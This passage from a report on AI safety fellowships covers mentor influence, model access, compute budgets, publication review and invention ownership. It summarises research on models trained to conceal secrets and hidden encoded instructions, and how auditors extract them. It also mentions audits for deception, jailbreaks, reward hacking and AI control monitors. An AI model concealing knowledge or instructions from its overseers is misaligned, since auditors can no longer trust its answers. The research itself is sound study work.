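| ARC | ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences | Joint decision with the mentor |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors | Mentors assign the direction |
| AI and biosecurity | Fellow, within broad themes | Fellow chooses, with the mentor's agreement |

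Fellows in the Anthropic stream can pitch their own projects, within limits. The primary mentor is whoever pitched the project, and MATS doesn't explain who fills that role when a fellow pitched it. Presumably a researcher has to agree to supervise the project, so a fellow couldn't pursue an idea that interests none of the mentors. Google DeepMind's fellows have a say in which project they get, but apparently less in which projects are offered.

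Nanda lets applicants choose their own problem when they apply. In 2025 he wrote that he was open to any application that showed strong research skill but would be more excited about those that matched his interests. He also supplied a long list of suggested problems. An ambitious applicant has good reason to pick from the list, so Nanda's preferences can influence the topic before the fellowship starts.

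All of this also happens outside labs. In the stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to carry it out, while the AI and biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude. MATS says fellows typically scope projects with their mentor in the early weeks. In winter 2023–24, mentors most often shaped the project rather than assigning it. So a fellow who avoids lab mentors will not necessarily have more freedom to choose a project.

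A second reply is that fellows can choose other streams. MATS has empirical applicants rank the streams they apply to, and many streams are outside the labs, on subjects from mathematical theory to protective equipment. This reply is stronger because fellows choose before any lab mentor has influence over them. But few applicants have several options. MATS makes each successful applicant a single offer, and someone whose offer is from a lab stream has to accept its range of topics or leave the program.

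The third reply is that experienced researchers choose better projects. Nanda argues that research taste, the ability to pick good problems and drop bad ones, takes years to develop because feedback is slow, but takes little time to apply. A mentor can therefore help a lot in an hour or two a week. This seems right for the quality of individual projects, and some fellows in the 2024 survey wanted their mentors to be more involved. But a mentor may be excellent at choosing among interpretability projects without having any special insight into how many people should work on interpretability.

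MATS relies on what it calls a "chain of trust", in which expert advisors assess mentors and mentors choose fellows. MATS explained after the winter 2024–25 selection that mentor applicants described the projects they might supervise, so the advisors could consider topics as well as reputations. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor for the coming summer and that about 30 advisors reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10%, rejected the bottom 40%, and used its own judgement for the rest. Among the new mentors in this middle group, it deliberately boosted those with agendas it considered promising but neglected.

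According to Kidd, about half the accepted mentors came from this middle group, so MATS had considerable room to counter a tilt toward the labs' interests. MATS also shares the names of good mentors it can't accept with other programs. However, Kidd doesn't say how many neglected agendas gained places. He also describes only which mentors get in, and the number of fellows each mentor takes matters just as much for the mix of research.

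Funders are another possible influence. Haimes suggested that MATS was choosing mentors to suit its funders. Kidd rejected that description, but said he had built the committee from the kinds of experts Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, would consult, and that the funder came to trust the results. In the early years, the funder's grant managers also discussed with MATS which research they wanted to support. If the funder's preferred experts and the labs' researchers already agree, a field shaped this way could end up close to the labs' interests without any lab pressing for it.

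Finding out whether that agreement is a problem would require evidence about research outcomes. Kidd mentioned citations, new organizations and placements as possible measures, and said it was "still hard to see the counterfactuals". Placements are a poor check on this bias because MATS relies partly on its committee's views to judge which employers matter. If the committee overrated the labs' research, fellows who went to work at the labs would look like successes.

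## Access terms: which models fellows can work on

Fellows can only take on projects that suit the models they can use. Some lab mentors work with their employer's unreleased models or study the internals of its commercial ones, but the public terms suggest that the fellows they mentor usually don't get similar access. MATS does not promise internal access to fellows in its Anthropic stream, and the labs offer little or none even to fellows they select and fund themselves. OpenAI rules it out, and Anthropic expects its fellows to work mainly with open models and public interfaces.

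### Levels of access

Open weights give a researcher the most freedom. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, train it further and record its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Through the paid interface, a customer can only send text to the company's servers and get text back. Methods that need only this exchange are called black-box, and methods that need the model's internals are called white-box.

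The labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models private. A fellow with only public access can therefore study the internals of a somewhat weaker model or the behavior of a stronger one, but usually not the internals of the strongest.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Research it permits | Do external fellows get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Run, retrain and inspect the model | Interpretability; training models with deliberate flaws | Yes |
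| Public paid interface | Send prompts and read replies | Tests of behavior; many control and oversight experiments | Yes |
| Research credits | The same, at lower cost | The same, on a larger scale | Yes, through donations to MATS; some may also qualify individually |
| Relaxed safeguards | Send prompts the company would normally block | Fuller tests of dangerous abilities | MATS doesn't promise it |
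| Unreleased models | Send prompts before the public can | Early tests of new abilities and behavior | MATS doesn't promise it |
| A lab's own weights and training systems | Inspect and change the lab's models | Interpretability on commercial models; trials of new training methods | MATS doesn't promise it |

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 of credit, valid for 12 months, for any of the company's publicly available models. The credit makes these models cheaper to use but doesn't give recipients special access. Recipients must still follow OpenAI's usual usage policies, so the credit doesn't relax any safeguards. This matters for fellows who study misuse, because their experiments can look like the behavior the policies prohibit.

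The timing is a poor fit for a three-month fellowship. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits can take up to four weeks to arrive after a decision. A MATS fellow who applied on their first day, 19 January 2027, would wait for the March review and might not get the credits until around the end of the program on 10 April.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar scheme, which offers free credits for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. This gives Anthropic some influence over which outside research it subsidizes, but a fellow whose program pays for model use has little need for the credits.

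### MATS's compute budgets

The maximum compute budget at MATS has quadrupled in three cohorts. MATS offered $12,000 for the whole program in summer 2026 and advertised $8,000 a month for autumn. For winter 2027, it set separate limits for technical and non-technical tracks.

| MATS cohort | Budget per month | Total for the main program |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $4,000 | $12,000 over 12 weeks |
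| Autumn 2026 | $8,000 | $20,000 over 10 weeks |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | Up to $8,000 | Up to $24,000 over 12 weeks |
| Winter 2027, technical | Up to $16,000 | Up to $48,000 over 12 weeks |

In the table, a month is four weeks, which seems to be how MATS calculates its winter stipend. Compute support continues in the extension phase, but MATS doesn't state the amount.

Fellows may spend much less than these budgets allow. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "basically, no one has compute limitations." He said fellows had to justify their spending with an actual project, and most used far less than the $12,000 then on offer. When someone occasionally needed more, MATS considered the proposal and moved money as needed.

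If that was right, MATS's large increase in the limit within the year is a little puzzling. Its winter 2027 announcement doesn't explain the change. Fellows' needs may have grown, since experiments with AI agents can use a lot of paid model time. MATS may also have wanted to keep up with Anthropic, which gives its own fellows about $15,000 a month.

MATS gives fellows access to commercial models through its organizational accounts and tops up their budgets when necessary. It also maintains its own computing cluster, but many experiments need so much customization that fellows prefer to rent machines from services such as RunPod. Companies also donate credits, which Kidd mentioned when asked about demand for the interface of Thinking Machines, an AI company.

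Some fellows find further resources outside the program. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning*, a 2025 interpretability paper that came out of MATS, thanks the TPU Research Cloud for computing resources. TPUs are Google's AI chips, so these fellows got help from Google DeepMind's parent company. Extra computing resources and money let fellows run more experiments, but they don't provide access to models that a lab hasn't released.

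### Which research needs a frontier model

Kidd thinks much interpretability work does not need a frontier model. Asked whether a researcher had to join a frontier company to do important work, he replied that plenty of interpretability researchers don't use frontier models and added, "You don't have access to them." He contrasted this with the position of people inside the labs. He presumably meant access to the models' internals, since anyone can pay to send prompts to a released frontier model.

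He argued that open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama now have roughly the abilities that frontier models had a little earlier, and that they have passed the level needed for excellent research. As evidence, he pointed to interpretability papers from MATS, EleutherAI and FAR.AI. Some questions might even suit much older models, and he thought plenty of work remained on the small version of GPT-2.

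Kidd was less sure about three other areas: weak-to-strong generalization, AI control and scalable oversight. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one and check whether the strong model learns the intended behavior or copies its supervisor's mistakes. AI control and scalable oversight can also rely on a weaker system to check a stronger one. Kidd said that researchers in these areas "kind of do need more data points" from frontier models, because the worrying cases are those where the weaker model can no longer supervise the stronger one. He also thought they still had a lot to learn from existing models.

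A fellow who needs a frontier model may not need internal access, though. Many control experiments can be run through the paid interface, with a strong commercial model as the untrusted model and a cheaper one as the monitor. Weak-to-strong experiments are harder this way because the researcher has to train the stronger model, which requires either open weights or a company that sells fine-tuning (further training on a customer's examples) for that model.

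It is harder to say whether results from open models carry over to frontier models. Kidd himself credits larger models with making some research possible, including the first interesting experiments on debate between models and most work on AI control. If new abilities keep bringing new problems, fellows who can study only the internals of weaker models will tend to start work on those problems late. But a technique that works on several generations of open models has a reasonable chance of working on the next generation, and lab employees can test whether it does.

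According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Neel Nanda's stream looks for problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI and concentrates on those that researchers can study with today's models. Some need access to a model's internals, while others only involve reading and editing its written reasoning. This approach favors projects for which fellows already have the tools, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about future models.

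### Does the mentor's access extend to fellows?

MATS says the lab mentors in its Anthropic stream "generally share infrastructure". The phrase more naturally suggests shared code, experiment templates or accounts, and probably doesn't promise internal access. MATS also used it for the summer 2026 megastream, and Anthropic is unlikely to have opened its training systems to that stream's OpenAI mentors.

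The mentors' own work can require much deeper access. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, for example, audits the company's production models by monitoring their neural activity for signs of deception or awareness of being tested. Outsiders can't do this through the paid interface. MATS mentions the work in Lindsey's biography but doesn't offer fellows a part in it.

If a lab gave outside trainees internal access, it would probably start with the people it had selected itself. But when OpenAI (2026) announced its own fellowship in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027, it promised mentoring, a stipend, computing support and credits, but stated that fellows "will not have internal system access."

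Anthropic leaves more room for exceptions. In its call for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it told applicants that they would "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public interfaces. Some fellows may therefore use internal systems for part of their work, but Anthropic doesn't mention any who do.

Anthropic's earlier collaborations loosely fit the same pattern. When it launched the fellowship, Anthropic cited 18 examples of prior research in the areas it planned to cover and marked the ten that came from its mentors' work with outside researchers. Those ten include work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), debate and reward hacking. They include neither of the two examples about models' internals, but two examples are too few to show a policy.

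Fellows' work can still end up inside the lab. Anthropic credits one of its fellows with a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks based on only a handful of attacks. The method became a key part of the safeguards for models at ASL-3, one of the company's risk levels. Other fellows, with Lindsey as one of their mentors, built an open-source tool for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an output. Outside researchers can now use it on supported models, while Lindsey's team studies the internals of Anthropic's production models.

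A MATS or LASR fellow, who by default has no contract with the mentor's employer, is therefore unlikely to get internal access. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) noted in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors of unreleased models could generally use only black-box methods. It would be odd for a lab to give a fellow on a three-month project more access than it gave those auditors.

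However, the comparison can't rule out exceptions, since a lab would not need to announce a side agreement with a fellow. The evidence from lab-run fellowships also covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it provides little information about Google DeepMind.

A mentor could also give a fellow limited access to an internal model without sharing a login. The fellow could develop a test on an open model and, if the employer approved, the mentor could run it on the internal one and report the result. The mentor would decide which experiments to run and what to disclose. This could be almost as useful as direct access for answering a single question, such as whether a detection method works on a newer model. It would be much slower for exploratory work, where each result suggests the next experiment.

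### A project on open models

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* shows how much a fellow can do with open weights. Bartosz Cywiński, its first author, did the work at MATS before LASR listed him as a supervisor from Google DeepMind. His co-authors included Samuel Marks and Rowan Wang of Anthropic, Nanda, and Arthur Conmy. They studied whether an auditor could discover information that a model had learned but would not output.

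To check an auditor's answers, the researchers needed models whose secrets they already knew, so they trained three kinds:

- **Secret word:** A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word such as "gold" without ever saying it. The team trained it on 300 conversations.
- **User's gender:** Another version of the same model answered questions as if it knew the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing. This took 500 examples.
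- **Hidden instruction:** Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions written in an encoded form while refusing to reveal them. This took about 43,000 examples.

Cywiński and colleagues then tried several ways to extract the secrets and gave the results to a smaller model, which had to guess each secret. In one black-box method, called prefilling, they wrote the start of the secret-keeping model's reply ("My secret is:") and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, in case it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant.

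The team used white-box methods to look for the secret in the model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words that seem most likely at that point. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features, many of which people can interpret. To find the most informative features, the team multiplied each feature's average activation by log(1/*d*), where *d* measures how often the feature is active in general. A feature that is active in almost every text therefore gets a low score.

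Prefilling gave the best results in all three settings. The white-box methods also consistently helped the auditor, but less. Prefilling does not require access to the model's internals, but it does require control over the start of the reply, which a company may not offer through its paid interface.

The project still needed open weights, because the team had to train the secret-keeping models and read their activations. The team also chose base models for which other researchers had already released sparse autoencoders. It used commercial models in a supporting role, with GPT-4 judging some of the answers. Several co-authors were affiliated with Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but none of these steps needed an unreleased model from either company. The team could also release its models and code for others to test.

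The main limitation is that the researchers planted the secrets themselves. Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make white-box methods look better than they are. To reduce this risk, the team added ten times as many unrelated examples to the two smaller datasets. It is uncertain how well the methods would find knowledge that a commercial model picked up in ordinary training. A lab employee would be better placed to find out, but would also not know the right answer in advance.

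### A project where stronger models matter more

Research on dangerous abilities depends more on having the latest models. In one project, AI agents looked for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In a simulated environment, the agents found exploits worth $4.6 million. They also found two previously unknown flaws.

Anthropic lists this as a project by two of its own fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, with Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng as mentors. Kidd called it a MATS paper and a collaboration with Anthropic's red team, the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Both descriptions could be right if people from both programs contributed, but the overlap makes it risky to use the project as evidence of what external fellows can access.

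In principle, a fellow could do this kind of research through a paid interface, because the agents only need to read code, write code and see what happens. The main benefit of internal access would be testing unreleased models, which could warn of what customers will soon be able to do as well as what they can do already. Neither Kidd nor Anthropic mentions unreleased models in describing the project, so it doesn't show that the fellows had internal access.

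### Did the gap widen in 2026?

The programs' terms don't document a widening gap in model access between fellows and their mentors, though restricted releases and tighter security at the labs in 2026 may have caused one. MATS's announcement for winter 2027 increases the compute budget and mentions no new limits on models. Anthropic's call for its next cohort, starting in January, keeps compute funding at about $15,000 a month. It no longer describes the infrastructure that fellows use, but it leaves some details to a separate job description, so the omission is weak evidence of a new policy. OpenAI has excluded fellows from internal systems since its fellowship launched, so that restriction isn't new.

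At least some fellows could use recent commercial models. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) relied mainly on Claude Opus 5 for coding help, with some use of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used language models to check its algebra. Two of its authors thanked MATS in October 2026 for making the project possible. The team used these models as research tools and didn't study them, so the example doesn't show whether fellows could test them without the usual safeguards.

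The gap in access between lab staff and fellows could widen even if fellows' terms stay the same. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, four MATS fellows, write that frontier developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. If a lab uses a model for months before releasing it, or never releases it, its staff can study behavior that fellows can't observe. Tighter security might narrow the gap for some mentors if it kept them from using a new model or its weights, though both they and their fellows would then be further behind the most capable models.

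Fellows can do some research on models they can't use. For example, Charnock and colleagues set out what information companies should disclose about the models they deploy internally. Their proposals will take effect only if companies agree to disclose this information or governments require it.

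## Papers and publication rules: what can be published and who approves it

Most fellows experiment on publicly available models, so their papers rarely need to contain a lab's secrets. But if a lab mentor is a co-author, the mentor's employer may have to approve the paper. Accounts from 2025 describe publication review at Google DeepMind as strict and getting stricter. Much less is publicly known about Anthropic's review, and neither company seems to have published its rules for 2026. No lab is publicly known to have blocked a fellow's paper, though a blocked paper would leave little public evidence.

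### From draft to release

The table traces a paper by a fellow and a lab mentor step by step. A step is "documented" if a program or employer has described it publicly, "reported" if it is known from accounts by staff or journalists, and "inferred" if it follows from the mentor's position as an employee.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting milestones | The primary mentor has the main say | Documented for MATS's megastream |
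| Writing | The fellow usually becomes first or joint first author | Documented for the megastream |
| Adding the mentor's code | Google reviews its employees' contributions to open-source projects | Documented for Google, unknown for Anthropic |
| Approval of the paper | Google DeepMind staff need approval before release | Reported |
| Approval of the paper | Anthropic staff probably need approval too | Inferred |
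| An objection from the employer | The authors wait, change the paper, publish without the mentor, or give up | Inferred |
| Release | The authors post a preprint or submit to a workshop or conference | Documented for LASR |

For the summer 2026 megastream, MATS told applicants that projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, often after further funding and mentoring. Cywiński's paper on models that keep secrets fits this description. His co-authors came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so both companies may have had to approve it. Co-mentoring across organizations gives a fellow more advice, but publication then has to wait for the slowest reviewer.

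An affiliation on a paper shows where an author worked, but not that the employer ran the project or endorsed the result. Posts that Senthooran Rajamanoharan has co-written on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, make this distinction clearer than most author lists do. One reports work done in the ninth MATS program under Neel Nanda and Rajamanoharan. Another is a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A third announces a June 2026 paper with 14 authors and identifies three as primary contributors and four as advisers.

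Code can need approval separately from the paper. Google requires a review, which it describes as quick, before employees contribute to any existing open-source project, whether or not Google owns the code, according to *Creating*, its public open-source guide for staff. The guide presumably covers Google DeepMind too, so a mentor there who fixes a bug in a fellow's public code may need permission. Google also asks interns to raise any planned release early because their end dates are fixed. Fellowships have fixed end dates too, so a fellow with a lab mentor would do well to ask about approval in the first weeks.

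Neither MATS nor LASR has publicly explained what happens if the mentor's lab objects to publication. The lab has no contract with the fellow by default, so it probably can't stop the fellow from publishing independent work, but it can tell the mentor not to take part. The fellow would then have to remove anything confidential and any material the lab owns, and might have to leave out a co-author who contributed a lot. Few fellows are likely to insist on publishing over the lab's objection, because they need the mentor's endorsement for an extension and a finished paper helps with job applications. They may prefer a weaker paper with the mentor's name on it to a dispute.

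A delay could also do a lot of damage. According to press accounts, Google DeepMind's rules include embargoes of up to six months, twice the length of the main MATS program. A fellow who finished a draft on 10 April 2027, the last day of the winter cohort, might be unable to publish until October, when a six-month extension would be nearly over. LASR teams would have even less room for a delay because they have to submit a paper before they leave. Nothing indicates that a fellow's paper has faced such an embargo.

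### What staff and journalists report about Google DeepMind

The most direct account comes from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google and now mentors in MATS's Anthropic stream. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined Google. He credited his papers to his "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say," though outsiders might have thought he was publishing without trouble.

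Carlini disagreed with the company's leadership on two points. He believes research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and scientific papers should be free of publicity language and legal hedging. The second point suggests review affected what papers said as well as whether they came out. He shared the details only with colleagues, so it is unclear which papers or passages were in dispute.

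Carlini also praised his day-to-day managers and blamed only the leadership. If he was right, a fellow whose mentor and mentor's manager are both helpful can still run into problems with the leadership. Carlini was well established, and he acknowledged that few people can leave a good job over a disagreement like this. A junior employee, or a mentor less willing to argue, might have dropped papers that he pushed through.

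His is one account by someone who was leaving because he was unhappy. However, the Financial Times reported similar complaints about four weeks later, and several outlets retold its story:

- The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's competitive position.
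- Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.
- ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind did not allow some papers at all, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.
- Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

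These retellings count as one report because they all draw on the same article. They differ slightly on the embargo, with ITdaily saying it sometimes applied to researchers' papers and Investing.com presenting it as an internal policy. Carlini could have been one of the seven scientists, so his account may not be fully independent, but he described the difficulty under his own name before the article came out. The evidence that review became stricter is therefore fairly good. The claim that Google DeepMind held back unflattering results is less certain because it depends on scientists whom the retellings do not name.

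Google DeepMind's safety researchers do not appear to have replied publicly, so it is unclear whether their papers go through the same process as papers on, say, faster training. A company protecting its lead has more reason to hide a training method than a way of detecting deception. But Carlini worked on security and privacy, and he was clearly not exempt.

Later publications suggest that the company did not shut down safety publishing. The csauthors bibliography *Neel Nanda* lists at least 68 papers by Nanda between 2021 and 2025, including at least five preprints from October 2025, half a year after the Financial Times report. The interpretability team released the paper with 14 authors in June 2026. In one of its research updates, the team reported that Gemini can take "undesired" actions. So Google DeepMind doesn't seem to forbid all bad news about Gemini, at least when it comes from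 the safety team. It could still have delayed or softened these publications, and none of them shows whether the 2025 rules remain in force.

### What is known about Anthropic

Anthropic's review process is harder to assess. Before joining, Carlini spent more than 20 hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his views on publishing security research. As he understood it, Anthropic keeps its work on training models and designing products private but publishes its safety research, because it believes safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage.

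Carlini was describing what he expected as a new employee, not his experience of having papers approved. He also admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances, so an ordinary Anthropic mentor, let alone a fellow, can't assume the same freedom. He planned to stay for a year and then reconsider. He seems to have still been there about a year and a half later, which suggests the arrangement has suited him well enough.

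Anthropic probably checks employees' papers before release, since employees know a lot about unreleased models. But it has not made public how long the check takes, who decides, or what the grounds for refusal are. Carlini's contrast between the two companies is therefore weak evidence about how either would treat a fellow's paper in 2026.

### Who owns the work

Owning research is different from having permission to publish it. A lab can forbid an employee to publish confidential information about an invention even if the employee owns the invention. It can also allow a paper about a method the company owns. Ownership matters mostly when a project produces an invention or code that someone may later want to sell, patent or reuse.

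Fellows usually own what they contribute. They are not the lab's employees, so the rules on employee inventions give the lab no claim to it. An agreement with the program or the lab could change this. MATS's description of its summer 2026 program and LASR's call for winter 2026 contain no terms on intellectual property or approval of papers. The contracts that fellows sign may include such terms, and a fellow could ask to see them before starting.

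The mentor's part is more complicated. Suppose an Anthropic safety researcher in California mentors in the evenings, on a personal laptop, and comes up with a new way to detect deception in language models. Many technology companies have employees sign over their inventions in advance, and Anthropic may do so too. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2870* gives the text of the California law that limits such clauses. An employer can't claim an invention that the employee developed entirely in their own time and without the company's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. There are two exceptions:

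1. The invention relates to the employer's business, or to research that the employer is doing or demonstrably expects to do.
2. The invention results from work the employee did for the employer.

The researcher worked in the evenings on their own laptop, which meets the basic conditions, provided no trade secret was involved. But the first exception very likely applies, because Anthropic does research on deception in its own models. The second could apply too if the idea grew out of the day job. An exception doesn't transfer the invention to the company automatically, but it lets the company claim the invention by contract.

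Charles Tait Graves writes in a New York University law journal that the idea of relation to the employer's business is broad and its boundaries remain unclear. A mentor who invented a better valve for a face mask would have a stronger case than one who invented an interpretability method. Programs want lab researchers for their expertise in what the labs study, which is where the California protection is weakest.

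The procedural rules also favor the employer. A company that asks an employee to sign over inventions must explain the protection in writing, as the Federal Circuit's *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020) notes. But in a dispute, the employee must prove that the protection applies, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2872*. A company may also require staff to disclose all their inventions in confidence, including those made jointly with others, and may review them to settle any issues, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2871*. A lab could therefore ask to see an invention by a mentor and a fellow before anyone had worked out who owned it.

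*Section 39* of the UK's official Manual of Patent Practice explains who owns an employee's invention under the Patents Act 1977. The rules apply to people who work mainly in the UK. The employer owns an invention if the employee made it in the course of normal or specially assigned duties, and those duties might reasonably be expected to lead to an invention. The employer also owns it if the employee made it in the course of their duties and had a special obligation to further the company's interests, as directors often do. Any other invention belongs to the employee, and a contract can't reduce the employee's rights.

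Employers can own what their employees invent at home in the evening. In *Prosyscor v Netsweeper* (2019), a former employee claimed ownership of website-filtering software that he had worked on at home, outside office hours and on his own computer. As Stevens & Bolton's *When does an employee own inventions* explains, the judge accepted that these facts can suggest that work falls outside normal duties. He still ruled for the employer, because creating such software was the man's job. A Google DeepMind researcher in London who is paid to invent interpretability methods would probably also lose a claim to one invented with a fellow outside office hours.

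Duties can also change without a new contract, which is why courts look beyond the original written terms, according to the Manual. If external mentoring came to be treated as a normal part of the job, the lab would have a stronger claim to inventions that came from the mentoring. The unanswered question of whether mentoring counts as work therefore also affects who owns those inventions.

| | California, section 2870 | UK, section 39 |
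|---|---|---|
| What the rule does | Limits what an employment contract can claim | Decides whether employer or employee owns an invention |
| Evening work | Necessary for protection, but not enough | A secondary factor |
| Main test | Relation to the employer's business or research | The employee's duties and what they might produce |
| Can a contract claim more? | Not for a protected invention | Not if it reduces the employee's rights |
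| A detection method from evening mentoring | The employer can probably claim it | Probably the employer's, if such research is part of the job |
| A better face-mask valve | Probably the employee's | Probably the employee's |

The last two rows apply the rules to the imagined mentors and are not the results of court cases. They assume the mentor made the invention, alone or with the fellow. If the fellow had the idea and the mentor only offered general advice, the lab would have a much weaker claim. In a close collaboration it may be hard to say afterwards who thought of what, so dated meeting notes would help both sides.

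Most safety papers consist of text, experiments and code, so copyright is at least as relevant as patents. Under *Part I Copyright* of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the employer is the first owner of a literary work that an employee makes in the course of employment, unless they have agreed otherwise. Freshfields' *Whose copyright is it anyway* describes an employee who argued that he had written software outside his job because he did most of it at home with his own equipment. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against him.

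Graves points out that in America, who owns a copyright depends on what the employee was hired to do and what they intended when creating the work, while a contract on inventions can apply regardless of either. The same code can therefore have a different owner depending on which rules a court uses.

Google makes an especially broad claim to its employees' work, telling them that it generally owns the rights to anything they develop during their employment. Business Insider quotes company documentation that extends this to most personal projects because Google's interests are "so wide and varied". Staff who want to keep the copyright in their own software can apply to a committee for a waiver. If an invention has nothing to do with the employee's duties, Google's claim to it may go further than British law allows. That legal limit probably makes little difference to a safety researcher who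 mentors in safety research, because the work is so close to the job.

### What the published record leaves out

MATS reports more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations, an average of about 79 each. The citations are unevenly spread. MATS reports an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of the publications have at least 59 citations each and the other 150 or so have at most 59.

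By early 2026, 446 people had gone through MATS, with roughly one publication for every two fellows. There could be harmless reasons why there aren't more, since fellows share papers, some projects fail, recent fellows haven't finished writing, and those who work on policy or found organizations may produce something else. MATS doesn't publish separate totals for lab mentors, so we can't tell from these figures whether fellows with lab mentors publish less, or more slowly, than others.

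LASR's results are a slightly better check because every team has to write a paper. *LASR Labs* (Riggs, Robertson and LASR Labs, 2025) reports that in 2023 four of five groups had papers accepted at workshops or at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In 2024, workshops at NeurIPS, another major conference, accepted all five papers. An employer's veto could therefore have blocked at most one group's paper in 2023, and ordinary rejection is a likelier explanation. But both years came before the reported tightening at Google DeepMind, and many LASR supervisors don't work at frontier labs. The acceptances also don't show what the authors cut or how long they waited.

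The effect of publication rules is hardest to detect when it stops a project from being proposed. A mentor who knows that a critical comparison of commercial models will cause months of trouble may never pitch it, and the fellow who picks from the remaining projects may not notice that anything is missing. Because no draft was rejected, even a complete log of the lab's decisions would not show the effect. The research interests of Conmy's stream stayed the same after he moved to Anthropic, but that tells us little because they are broad enough to include both welcome and unwelcome results.

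MATS could learn more by comparing fellows' midway research plans with their eventual papers and having its research managers ask about any plans that disappeared or changed a lot. It could also compare the time from finished draft to release for fellows with lab mentors and fellows with nonprofit mentors. A longer wait for fellows with lab mentors wouldn't prove that review was the cause, since their projects may differ in other ways, but very similar waits would make a serious delay from review less likely.

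The labs could provide the data MATS doesn't have by publishing yearly totals of papers submitted for review, approved, changed and refused, with the median wait and the general reason for each refusal. They could do this without revealing the contents of any paper. An anonymous survey is probably the best way to learn about projects that mentors never proposed, especially if it includes people who have since left the labs and can compare the projects they pitched while working there with those they would pitch now.

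### Reasons for review and the risk of bias

Some review before publication is easy to justify. Publishing a new flaw in a smart contract before anyone fixes it could help thieves. A mentor may also accidentally reveal what they know about unreleased models or security measures. Fellows are often new to research and may not recognize a dangerous detail, so an experienced reviewer could protect both them and the public.

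Carlini replies that security research needs openness because no organization can solve the problems alone. This is a good argument for publishing by default, but it still allows a short delay for a specific danger. The reasons in the Financial Times report are to protect a commercial lead or Gemini's reputation. Neither makes anyone safer, and a company that judges research on its own models has an obvious conflict of interest.

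Withholding even a few unfavorable results could distort the evidence considerably. Suppose researchers test a safeguard ten times and it works five times. If the company releases all five successes but only two of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 71% instead of 50%, even though every published paper may be accurate.

Other researchers can repeat most fellows' experiments on an open model, so a lab that blocked one of these papers would often only delay the finding, and it has little security reason to do so. Blocking results from a lab's unreleased models is more troubling. The lab may have a real need for secrecy, but outsiders can't repeat the work or tell whether the company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. An independent reviewer with access to the models could tell, if the labs agreed to let someone outside the company see the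 papers they refuse.

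## Alumni records: how many fellows go to frontier labs

Neither MATS nor LASR seems to have published how many of its former fellows work at frontier labs. They report the share working anywhere in AI safety, with figures ranging from 75% to 90%. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, examines 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and gives the only public estimate of the share working at frontier labs outside safety teams, about 4.5%. There is no public percentage for those doing safety work at the labs, the outcome a lab mentor seems most likely to affect.

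The table lists the three outcomes separately. Former fellows on an Anthropic safety team and those at UK AISI both count as working in AI safety, so the figure in that column can be high whether many or few former fellows are at the labs.

| Source | People covered | Any AI safety work | Safety work at a frontier lab | Other work at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | Included, not separated | Not separated; 1.4% in capabilities work anywhere |
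| MATS extension follow-up, December 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time, 22% partly | No clear case among those who planned it | 1 person |
| MATS, pre-2025 alumni | About 270 | 80% | Not given | Not given |
| MATS, pre-2026 alumni | About 446 | 75% | Not given | Not given |
| Clay, nine fellowships | 647 profiles | About 80% | Not given | About 4.5% |
| LASR Labs | Not given | 90% | Not given | Not given |

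### Work of any kind in AI safety

The most detailed source is a survey that MATS ran in early to mid-2024 among people from its first four programs, the last of which was in summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% described themselves as working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% as doing alignment research independently. MATS added the two groups to get 78%, but independent research can mean living on a short grant, so the share with a job in the field was closer to half.

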